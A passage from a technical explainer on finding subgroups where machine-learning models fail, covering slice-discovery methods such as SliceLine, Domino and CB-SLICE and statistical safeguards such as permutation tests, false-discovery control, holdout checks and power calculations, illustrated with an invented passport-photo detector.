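A program could group the 200 reported photos by similarity and would probably put many of the clear-frame photos together. But the model failed on every reported photo, so every group has a failure rate of 100%. The program would form the same groups in the unequal-reporting scenario, where the model fails equally often on all frames.

Even a complete list of failures would not be enough. In that scenario, 800 of the 1,000 misses involve other frames, so the largest groups of failures would too, simply because most of the photos do.

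Adding correct cases helps only if they are in the right proportion. Suppose staff pool the 200 reports with 1,000 random unreported photos. In the unequal-reporting scenario, the pool would contain about 319 photos of clear frames, of which 121 are misses (38%), and 881 other photos, of which 87 are misses (10%). A search of this pool would show clear frames failing almost four times as often as other photos, although the true rates are equal. To avoid this, staff can weight the photos as they would in an uneven audit sample, or leave out the reports and use a random sample of all photos. A random sample would contain only about 10 misses per 1,000 photos, which is very few to group.

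Researchers have mostly tested these methods on labelled collections with thousands of cases. For the worked examples below, suppose that staff have checked all 100,000 passport photos and that the detector misses 3% of clear frames and 0.5% of the rest, as in the unequal-failure scenario.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

The first family of methods needs a table with a column for each attribute, such as frame type, lighting and time of day. A slice is the set of cases that share one or more values, such as all cases with clear frames in the evening.

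*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, which compares the model's average loss inside each slice with its average loss on all other cases. *Loss* measures how wrong the model was. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, so the difference between the two averages is the slice's *lift*, which is the failure rate inside the slice minus the failure rate outside it. For clear frames, the lift is 3% − 0.5% = 2.5 percentage points.

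A slice has to pass two tests. Welch's t-test checks whether the difference could easily be chance, and the effect size measures how large the difference is relative to the spread of the individual losses:

$$\phi=\sqrt2\,\frac{\bar\ell_S-\bar\ell_{S'}}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}$$

Here $\bar\ell_S$ and $\sigma_S^2$ are the mean and variance of the loss inside the slice, and $S'$ is everything outside it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

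Chung and colleagues give the example of a model that uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its average loss was higher for people in professional occupations (0.45) than for men (0.41), but the effect size was smaller for professionals (0.18) than for men (0.28). Women, the comparison group for men, had an average loss of 0.22, while the model did only moderately better on non-professionals than on professionals.

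Slice Finder searches single attributes first, then pairs, then triples, until it has found as many slices as the developer requested. It ranks slices with fewer conditions first and, among slices with the same number of conditions, larger ones first. Once "clear frames" has passed, Slice Finder does not also report "clear frames and evening".

An effect size threshold can miss important slices when failures are rare. For clear frames, the formula gives an effect size of about 0.19, so a threshold of 0.2 would reject a slice where the model fails six times as often as on the rest. A developer whose model seldom fails would need a lower threshold.

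The number of combinations is the main practical difficulty. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are about 3.5 billion possible slices. Slice Finder limits the work by stopping early, so it may miss the worst slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring ones. Their score balances a slice's errors against its size:

$$\text{score}=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

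where $\bar e_S$ is the average error in the slice, $\bar e$ is the average over all $n$ cases, $|S|$ is the number of cases in the slice, and $\alpha$ sets how much the error rate counts. A slice has to score above 0. If the input consists only of reports, every case is an error, the first bracket is 0 for every slice, and none can score above 0.

The value of $\alpha$ determines which slice ranks first. The table shows the score for each of the three membership rules for clear frames from the earlier invented example.

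| Rule | Photos | Failure rate | Score, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | Score, $\alpha$ = 0.8 | Score, $\alpha$ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourless see-through rims only | 12,000 | 3.75% | −2.29 | 0.73 | 2.25 |
| All see-through rims | 20,000 | 3% | −1.00 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| See-through rims, thin metal frames or no rims | 50,000 | 1.6% | −0.20 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

When $\alpha$ is 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm list as the default in their algorithm, no slice of any dataset can score above 0. For example, a slice with a fifth of the cases can have at most five times the average error. Even if it reaches that maximum by containing every error, the two brackets cancel out, giving a score of 0. The developer therefore has to set $\alpha$ higher.

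SliceLine avoids scoring billions of slices by relying on the fact that adding a condition can never make a slice larger or add errors to it. If only 700 photos show mirrored lenses and the minimum slice size is 1,000 (1% of the data, SliceLine's default), the program can skip the mirrored-lens slice and every combination that includes mirrored lenses.

The program can also skip slices that are large enough but have too few errors. Suppose 2,000 photos show tinted lenses, and the detector missed 20 of them. Any narrower slice, such as tinted lenses in poor light, has at most 20 misses and between 1,000 and 2,000 photos. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, the best score it could reach is about −2.5, so the program skips all these narrower slices. The program could not take this shortcut using the failure rate alone, because adding a condition can raise or lower that rate.

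### Grouping cases in a learned representation

Images, sound and free text often come without columns for attributes, such as frame type in passport photos. For these data, the second family of methods uses an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network computes for each case. Similar cases tend to get similar lists, so a program can look for groups of similar cases where the model does badly before anyone has named an attribute.

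The Spotlight, a method by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, takes its embeddings from the last hidden layer of the model under test. It places a soft-edged ball somewhere in that space and gives each case $i$ a weight that falls with its distance from the centre:

$$k_i=\max\left(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\;0\right)$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding, $\mu$ is the centre and $\tau$ controls the width. The program then moves and resizes the ball until the weighted average loss is as high as possible, provided the weights add up to a minimum size. Without that minimum, the ball would shrink around a single bad error. To find a second group, the program lowers the losses of the cases it has already covered and runs again.

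d'Eon and colleagues tried it on a model that predicts the perceived gender of a face. The first five groups were faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. On Amazon reviews, it picked out reviews in Spanish, which a model trained only on English consistently rated as negative. Simply listing the worst errors would have been less useful, since those were almost all reviews whose star rating contradicted the text. The results were weaker for chest X-rays, partly because the researchers lacked the radiological knowledge to recognise what the images in a group had in common.

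Domino differs in two ways. It takes its embeddings from a separate model such as CLIP, which was trained on pictures with their captions, and it divides all the cases into groups at once. It assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden slices, and that each slice has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of model predictions. Domino looks for the slices that make the observed data most likely, by maximising

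$$\sum_i\log\sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of case $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the model's prediction. The program starts from a rough guess, works out how likely each case is to belong to each slice, re-estimates the slices from those memberships, and repeats.

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much errors affect the grouping. At 0, the formula is ordinary clustering by appearance, so clear frames the detector recognised would be grouped with clear frames it missed. As $\gamma$ rises, Domino separates misses from successes more strongly, even if the photos look alike. If $\gamma$ is very high, a slice may consist entirely of misses that have little else in common.

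After finding a slice, Domino describes it in words. CLIP's embeddings of phrases can be compared with its embeddings of pictures, so Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the closest phrase from a prepared list of thousands. For the passport detector, the subtraction would remove what all photos of glasses share and, with luck, leave something near "transparent". Domino can only return phrases that are on its list. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) quotes "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the descriptions that methods of this kind can produce.

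### What newer methods changed

HiBug2 also searches by attribute, but it uses a language model to fill in the table. GPT compares pairs of images and suggests attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. It then gives every image a value for each attribute. Because the attributes are named before the search, a person can read every slice immediately. HiBug2 searches combinations much as SliceLine does, and drops any slice with fewer than 10 images or with better results than the broader slice it came from. For slices with four attributes, this was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination.

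Chen and colleagues counted slices, each defined by three attributes, on which a model scored at least 0.2 below its overall result. ResNet18, an image classifier, had 1,086 such slices when sorting pictures of five kinds of bear, and one of them suggested that it confused white teddy bears with polar bears. Four models that locate cars and pedestrians had between 2,014 and 4,808 each. The worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among the four detection models but by 31% among three bear classifiers, so the detection models apparently do poorly on the same scenes.

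Thousands of slices are too many to investigate, and because a slice can have as few as 10 images, some are bound to fail by chance. Two wrong tags in a slice of 10 images can also change its accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is the entire margin that defines a failing slice. Chen and colleagues argue that an occasional wrong tag is unlikely to matter because it barely changes a slice's average, but this holds only for large slices.

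They also tested whether the slices help repair a model. Adding 500 images chosen from ResNet18's worst slices raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images raised it to 81.7%, so almost two thirds of the gain came from having more data of any kind. For the car and pedestrian detector, random images barely helped, while targeted ones raised its score from 0.651 to 0.683.

Domino and HiBug2 get their descriptions from a second model, which may describe something in the images that had nothing to do with the error. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts a set of named concepts and then derives its answer from those alone. A concept bottleneck model that checks passport photos for glasses might predict "visible rim" and "glare on lens" before deciding between "glasses" and "no glasses".

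CB-SLICE switches each concept on and off and keeps the ones that change the model's answer most. It then clusters the misclassified cases by what the model predicted for those concepts, and labels each cluster with the concepts that best define it. In a bird classifier, it found land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of the birds with that feature in the dataset were water birds. The model classified about 80% of land birds on water backgrounds correctly, although those backgrounds are the usual explanation for errors on this dataset.

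The method requires concept labels for the training data and a model of the right type, so staff can't simply run it on an existing detector. It also clusters only failures, so staff would still have to count the correct cases that fit each description.

When a language model writes text, there is often no right answer to grade it against. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) therefore compares two models and looks for contexts where one predicts the next word better than the other. Each word in about 80 million words of text gets a list of 768 numbers for its context, plus the probability that each model gave it. A *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rebuilds each list from a small selection of 3,000 learned features, then finds recurring patterns. The researchers kept a feature if the two models' probabilities differed enough on its most typical words. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe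 each feature they kept, and corrected or discarded poor descriptions by hand.

Larger models did better on archaic spelling and dialect. The chat version of Llama 2 7B was worse than the base version at predicting text overall, but better on 17 of the 26 features that separated them. Tjuatja and Neubig also took eight strings, such as tabs and "https", that one of two models had predicted better, and tested whether that model wrote them more often when generating text. The difference was statistically significant for six. These results are relative, so both models may still do badly on a feature where one does better.

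### Scoring methods on planted slices

It is hard to tell whether a method has found the right slices when nobody knows where the model fails, so researchers create the failures deliberately. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some they made a subgroup rare in the training data, in others they gave it wrong labels, and in the rest they made the answer correlate with an irrelevant feature. They then withheld the subgroup's identity and checked whether a method could recover it.

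The usual measure is *precision at 10*. For each slice a method returns, take the 10 cases it considers most typical and count how many belong to the planted slice. If 7 of the 10 show clear frames, the score is 0.7. With several planted slices, each is matched to its best discovered slice, and the results are averaged:

$$\text{precision at 10}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\frac{\left|\text{top}_{10}(S_j)\cap S_i^*\right|}{10}$$

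where the $S_i^*$ are the $m$ planted slices and the $S_j$ are the discovered ones.

Domino identified 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of the photograph settings. But when the researchers had tied the answer to an irrelevant feature, sorting cases by true label and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model.

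Konforti and colleagues ran a later comparison on four datasets with known problems. The table shows precision at 10 for concept bottleneck models trained in two stages, starting with the concepts.

| Dataset | Spotlight | HiBug2 | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
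| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE has the highest score in every row, though it ties with an older method, GEORGE, on cats and dogs at 0.83. But the comparison somewhat favours CB-SLICE. Konforti and colleagues think it does well partly because it looks only at failures, and a planted slice makes up a larger share of failures than of all cases. In the passport example, 10 random photos would average 0.2 for clear frames, and 10 random misses would average 0.6.

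Results also vary with who runs the test. The Spotlight scored close to zero here, but when d'Eon and colleagues ran 600 trials, it usually recovered most of a planted group and few other cases. It also did badly in the Domino comparison, but they suspect that comparison used unsuitable settings.

A high score on planted slices may not carry over to unknown failures, partly because the formula takes the best match and ignores the other slices, so false leads don't lower the score. Twenty groups of 10 random passport photos would score about 0.45 for clear frames, because one of the twenty is likely to contain four or five of them by luck. A developer who received those twenty groups would not know which one to believe. Chance matters less for rarer slices.

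Planted slices also have to be defined by labels already in the dataset, such as blonde hair or an outdoor setting. A real failure might depend on the angle of a reflection, which has no label and perhaps no common name. A real model can also have weaknesses besides the planted one, so a method may be marked wrong for finding a genuine problem. To prevent that, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated models whose remaining errors are random, which makes the scoring fairer but the models less realistic. Eyuboglu's and d'Eon's teams both warn that a developer may feel falsely reassured when a search finds nothing.

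### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

A group of photos is of little use until someone describes what is wrong with it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They trained a model to recognise objects in everyday photos and ran Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, on its results for airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. As a baseline, they made groups of randomly chosen errors.

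Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photos and wrote down where they thought the model did badly. They did not know which method had produced which group. The researchers then searched the dataset for photos that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general.

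Of the 180 hypotheses, 136 had at least 15 matching photos and could be checked, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The excluded hypotheses may well have been about rarer situations, so the study provides less evidence about those.

Students' hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when the photos in a group obviously belonged together. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted a student's description, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses. This can happen because both methods select for errors. Suppose 5,000 passport photos show round frames and the detector misses 50 of them, which matches its average miss rate of 1%. A method could still return a group of 20 photos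 containing 15 of those misses. Someone looking at the group would blame round frames because they wouldn't see the 4,950 successes.

The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave the same explanation for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30%, they gave three different explanations. Several students asked to see more photos, and one wanted to test the description by looking up other photos that fitted it, which would have turned up the ones the model got right that the students had not been shown.

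### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

Hospitals usually check a model's accuracy by sex, age and other recorded attributes, which may have little to do with where it fails. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, compared that practice with slice discovery. They trained a model to detect an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They then used a simplified version of Domino to learn groups from 22,263 images, and measured the model's performance on another 22,281. This version forms groups without using the true diagnosis, so a hospital could also use it to sort new images that no doctor has labelled.

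The method produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across 17 groups based on recorded attributes. After correction for the number of comparisons, accuracy in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 attribute-based groups differed significantly from accuracy for all other patients.

The researchers caution that some of this spread may come from differences in how common the condition was, since it affected 8% of images in one group and 61% in another. The effect can be large. Overall, the model had a sensitivity of 0.47 (the share of enlarged hearts it detected) and a specificity of 0.94 (the share of normal hearts it passed). Accuracy combines the two:

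$$\text{accuracy}=\text{prevalence}\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\text{prevalence})\times\text{specificity}$$

If the model performed identically on everyone, its accuracy would be 0.90 where 8% of images show the condition and 0.65 where 61% do. Differences in prevalence could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.61 and 0.92.

Bissoto and colleagues reply that measures unaffected by prevalence also varied. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, and AUROC (the chance that the model scores a random diseased image higher than a random healthy one) ranged from 0.67 to 0.89. Variation in these measures is better evidence of real differences, but the method forms its groups partly from the model's predictions. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model called almost every image positive, which gave a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Sorting any model's cases by its answers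 would produce a group like that, even if the model worked equally well for all patients. The lowest-accuracy group was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the other patients.

This objection applies less to the other groups if they correspond to something outside the model. The researchers compared each group with the recorded attributes and found the strongest links with how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side, and with objects such as tubes. The model's sensitivity was 0.10 for a group of mostly male patients with a high body mass index, and the researchers suggest that doctors check such patients' images themselves. The group with the second-lowest accuracy included many images with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on 200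 images with pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

Some groups matched no recorded attribute, or matched the same attributes as another group whose results were quite different. The study suggests having a specialist look through the images in these groups for a shared feature, and says that the associations it found do not establish what causes the errors.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Metadata* that groups found only in an embedding may not tell clinicians what failed or why. Their system, CAPRA, instead estimates named attributes such as age band and image quality from each image, and corrects the estimates using a small set of images with recorded attributes. The resulting groups already have names, but they can only reveal failures along the chosen attributes. Using these groups in training had mixed results. With one training method, accuracy on the worst group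 rose from 66.9% to 79.0% for retinal photographs, and with another it fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for chest X-rays.

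## How can a real pattern be told from a chance one?

Anyone who searches enough slices will nearly always find one that looks bad by chance. Suppose staff in the invented passport example check 1,000 random photos from each of 20 slices, and the detector's true miss rate for glasses is 1% in every slice. They should expect about 10 misses per slice, but the slice with the most misses will typically have about 16. If they report only that slice, they will estimate its failure rate at 1.6%, but checking another 1,000 photos from it will probably give about 1%.

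### Why the largest difference is usually exaggerated

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. An observed rate combines the true rate with luck, and choosing the highest one favours slices where luck pushed it up. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study the problem in companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the best performer. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the true averages of two versions and $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ are the observed ones, then

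$$E[\max(\hat\mu_1,\hat\mu_2)]\ge\max(\mu_1,\mu_2)$$

In the simulations, the uncorrected figure did best when the versions differed greatly. When the versions were similar, choosing the winner on one part of the data and measuring it on another worked better. A developer therefore has the most reason to measure the worst slice again when the slices barely differ.

Real differences are exaggerated too if people only report the statistically significant ones. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, proved that this exaggeration grows as *power*, the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size, falls. Suppose the detector misses 1.5% of one kind of photo and 1.0% of another, and staff check 1,000 of each. The power is about 17%, and by van Zwet and Cator's formula, the differences that reach significance will average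 about 2.5 times the real one. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme example from Gelman and Carlin, in which power was 6%, significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

### Why reports cannot confirm the pattern they suggested

Suppose a developer reads the first 20 passport reports, looking for anything they have in common. Suppose also that 20 unrelated properties each appear in 20% of all photos and affect neither failure nor reporting. The chance that at least one of these properties appears in 8 or more of the 20 reports, at least twice the expected 4, is still 48%. The developer would have chosen that property for its high count, so using the same reports as evidence for it would be circular analysis, one of the errors Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) describe in *Ten common statistical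 mistakes to watch out for*.

One remedy is to fix the hypothesis in advance or test it on different data. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to a blanket ban on using data twice. Reusing data is a problem only when the choice of what to test depends on the result being tested. Staff can pick the five most common frame types in an audit sample and test them on that same sample, because the number of photos of each type does not depend on which ones the detector missed.

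If a pattern is due to chance, the property's share should fall back to about 20% in new reports. But neither new reports nor the sequential tests on incoming reports can distinguish a higher failure rate from a difference in reporting, so staff need a new audit sample to confirm a higher failure rate.

### Three checks on one small example

Suppose staff draw 4,000 passport photos at random and randomly split them into a discovery set and a *holdout set* of 2,000 each. The holdout set is for checking patterns, so nobody looks at its results yet. Staff list ten properties in advance, then find 20 misses in the discovery set. In this invented example, only clear frames really affect the failure rate.

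| Property | Photos with it, of 2,000 | Misses, of 20 | Lift (percentage points) | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear frames | 400 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Taken at kiosk 4 | 200 | 6 | 2.2 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| Taken in the morning | 800 | 13 | 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.03 |
| Seven others | | | | above 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.10 |

The p-values come from a *permutation test*. To test clear frames, a program keeps each photo's result but shuffles the frame labels, so that 400 random photos count as "clear". On average, 4 of the 20 misses fall among them. The program repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled lift is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. About one shuffle in 11,000 would put 12 or more misses in the clear group.

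Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend calculating the p-value as

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

where $m$ is the number of shuffles and $b$ is the number that equal or beat the real result. If none of 999 shuffles does, the p-value is 0.001. Using $b/m$ instead would give zero, which no correction for multiple tests can raise. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, Phipson and Smyth calculate, about 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none of them had any effect.

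The test also assumes that the photos are interchangeable, so if some travellers took several, the program should shuffle travellers instead of photos.

If ten independent properties make no difference, there is a 40% chance that at least one will have a p-value of 0.05 or less. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests, which here gives 0.005. Only clear frames have a p-value that low. The correction keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it makes real patterns easier to miss.

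Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of findings that are false instead. The *false discovery rate* is that share averaged over many repetitions of the study, counting it as zero whenever there are no findings. Their procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $i$ for which

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{i}{m}\,q$$

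where $q$ is the accepted false discovery rate. It then keeps every property up to that rank. With $q$ at 10%, the third p-value in the table is above its limit (0.036 against 0.03), but the second is below its own (0.011 against 0.02), so staff keep clear frames and kiosk 4.

Benjamini and Hochberg reanalysed a trial of heart attack treatments with 15 comparisons. The p-value for lower mortality was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. It was above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 but below their new procedure's limit of 0.013. They proved that the procedure works for independent tests. It also works under some kinds of dependence, which matters here because slices often overlap.

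One of the two passport findings is false, which is possible because the 10% limit applies to the average over many audits. The holdout set gives staff another chance to catch it. Before looking at that set, they decide to confirm a pattern only if its lift there has the same direction as before and is at least 1 percentage point. Suppose the holdout set also has 20 misses, 400 photos of clear frames, and 200 photos from kiosk 4. If 11 of the misses are in clear frames, the lift is 2.2 points, so staff confirm the pattern. If 2 are from kiosk 4, its failure rate is 1%, the same as everywhere else, so staff drop that pattern.

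A holdout check like this is not enough by itself. A kiosk with no effect would still pass about 13% of the time, because 4 misses out of 20 are enough to pass. Staff should report the lift from the holdout set, because that set played no part in choosing the pattern. Even that figure will be slightly too high on average if they report only the patterns that pass.

### JANUS, a procedure that uses decoys

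*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure for auditing language models that combines shuffling with a holdout check. An auditor starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and splits the questions into discovery and holdout sets. The rule for defining the properties must be settled before anyone sees the errors in the discovery set.

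JANUS then makes *decoys*. Each decoy is a copy of a randomly chosen property with its yes and no labels shuffled across the discovery questions. It applies to as many questions as the original but has no real connection with the errors, so its lift is due to chance. For any threshold $\tau$, let $R(\tau)$ be the number of real properties whose lift is at least $\tau$ in either direction, and $D(\tau)$ the number of decoys. With $L$ real properties and $K$ decoys, the estimated share of false findings is

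$$\widehat{\text{FDP}}(\tau)=\frac{(L/K)\,D(\tau)}{\max(1,R(\tau))}$$

The numerator scales the number of decoys that pass to the number of real properties. JANUS tries the size of each real lift as a threshold and chooses the smallest one for which this estimate is at most 10%. For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, six properties can pass together if at most 12 decoys do, since (10/200) × 12 / 6 = 10%.

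JANUS then tests each property that passes against the holdout set. It confirms the property if there are enough questions both with and without it, the lift has the same sign as before, and the size of the lift is at least 10 percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues audited Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, on three sets of questions. They wrote one set themselves so that they would know what made it difficult. In each of its 160 questions, the model had to find a renewal code hidden in a document full of tables. It could look up a project's code directly in half of them, but the rest required three lookups, from project to vendor to subsidiary to code. The model got 102 of the 160 right, failing on 65% of the three-lookup questions and 7.5% of the direct ones. In several errors, it returned the vendor or subsidiary instead of the code.

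JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties it tested:

| Property | Failure rate with it | Failure rate without it | Discovery lift | Holdout lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain | 65.0% | 7.5% | +0.67 | +0.48 |
| Long chain, indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| Long chain, indirect question, confusingly similar rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | +0.44 | +0.34 |
| Long chain, confusingly similar rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | +0.27 | +0.42 |
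| Long chain, tables flattened into running text | 57.5% | 29.2% | +0.27 | +0.30 |
| Needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | −0.25 | −0.30 |

The three largest discovery lifts shrank on the holdout set and the three smallest grew, as one would expect if chance had helped decide their order. The first five properties all involve long chains, so Repantis and colleagues count them as one pattern rather than five.

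The other two audits used public benchmarks. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and the model answered 84 of 150 correctly. LongBench v2 tests understanding of long texts. The audit included only its 115 shortest eligible questions, and the model answered 56 correctly. JANUS tested 7 properties on MuSiQue and 41 on LongBench v2, and none passed even the discovery stage. But SliceLine picked out groups with failure rates of 55% to 57% on MuSiQue and 85% to 93% on LongBench v2.

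A large discovery lift can be misleading. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 properties had a discovery lift of at least 10 points, but only one property beat 95% of the decoys. That property was a high density of entity phrases in the question. The model got these questions wrong less often, but the lift shrank from −0.36 on the discovery set to −0.05 on the holdout set.

### False alarms and missed patterns in JANUS

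The decoys had no advantage over standard tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, applied to permutation p-values with the same 10% limit and the same holdout check, confirmed the same six properties and none on the benchmarks. It also gave fewer false reports than the decoys. To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times within each set, so that any pattern found afterwards had to be false. They also simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern built in.

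| Audit | Any false pattern confirmed, Benjamini–Hochberg | Any false pattern confirmed, JANUS | Real 10-point difference confirmed by JANUS | Real difference that JANUS confirms about 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled questions | 1.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 1.6% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 1.4% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 46–47 points |

The high rate of false reports on LongBench v2 comes partly from using too few decoys. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, a lone property fails if even one decoy matches it, because the estimate is then 41%. If it beats all 100, the estimate is zero, and with 41 properties this happens fairly often by luck. In a separate run, using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate of false confirmations from 8.4% to 3.7%, which is still more than twice the Benjamini–Hochberg rate.

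The simulations also suggest caution about a single confirmed pattern in a small audit. On LongBench v2, JANUS was more likely to confirm a false pattern when no real one existed than to confirm a real difference of 10 points. The six properties confirmed in the controlled audit are much more convincing because the long-chain difference was very large.

JANUS requires an observed holdout lift of at least 10 points, so a larger sample would help it detect differences well above 10 points but not smaller ones. If the true difference is 6 points, more data brings the estimate closer to 6 and makes the pattern less likely to pass. A developer who wants to detect a difference that small therefore has to set a lower minimum before starting.

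### Why "not confirmed" does not mean "absent"

Claude Haiku 4.5's errors may follow a pattern that the benchmark audits didn't find. Even if one of the tested properties raised its failure rate by 10 points, JANUS would probably have missed it. The auditors may also have left the important property off their list. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* (Gan, 2025) explains that a non-significant result can mean either that there is no effect or that the sample was too small to find it, and that the test alone can't distinguish the two.

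To argue that a difference is absent, a developer has to say how large a difference would matter. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the data rule out differences of that size in both directions. At the 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits.

Suppose half a percentage point is the smallest difference that would matter to the passport office. If staff check 1,000 photos from each of two kiosks and find 10 misses at each, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval is about −0.73 to +0.73 points. The result is inconclusive because that interval includes differences large enough to matter. With 5,000 photos and 50 misses from each kiosk, the interval would be about −0.33 to +0.33 points, and staff could conclude that any difference is too small to matter.

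### How many cases are enough

The sample size should be settled before the audit. By convention, researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, which means accepting a 20% chance of missing a real difference of the size they planned for. To compare true failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of cases needed in each group is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

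The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. For the invented clear frames, with failure rates of 3% and 0.5%, this gives

$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.0291+0.004975)}{0.025^2}\approx 430$$

In *Statistical primer*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) recommend a slightly longer formula, which adds only about three photos. Both formulas are approximations, and with so few failures (about 13 in one group and 2 in the other), an exact permutation test would have somewhat less power, around 77%.

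Smaller differences require far more cases. The last column below uses the Bonferroni limit for ten properties, 0.5% instead of 5%.

| True failure rates | Cases per group, one property | Cases per group, ten properties |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.5% | 430 | 725 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 3,900 |
| 1.5% and 1.0% | 7,700 | 13,100 |

If the model failed on 1.5% of photos with clear frames and 1.0% of other photos, staff would have to look through about 38,500 random photos to find the 7,700 with clear frames needed to detect the difference. A developer who can't review that many can still report the observed difference with its confidence interval, but should not treat a non-significant result as evidence that the failure rates are the same.

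### What a confirmed pattern establishes

A pattern that passes these checks on a random sample is probably a real association, meaning that cases with the property fail at a different rate from cases without it. But the property may not cause the difference. JANUS confirmed that the model failed more often on questions combining long chains with flattened tables (57.5%) than on all other questions (29.2%). However, the published counts imply that it failed on 72.5% of long-chain questions with ordinary tables, so among long-chain questions, flattened tables went with fewer errors. The combination had a higher failure rate than all other questions because most of those questions had short chains, which the model rarely got wrong.

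Clear frames could likewise pass every check if the real cause were how low on the nose people wear them.

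## Does the suspected cause still matter when other differences are held fixed?

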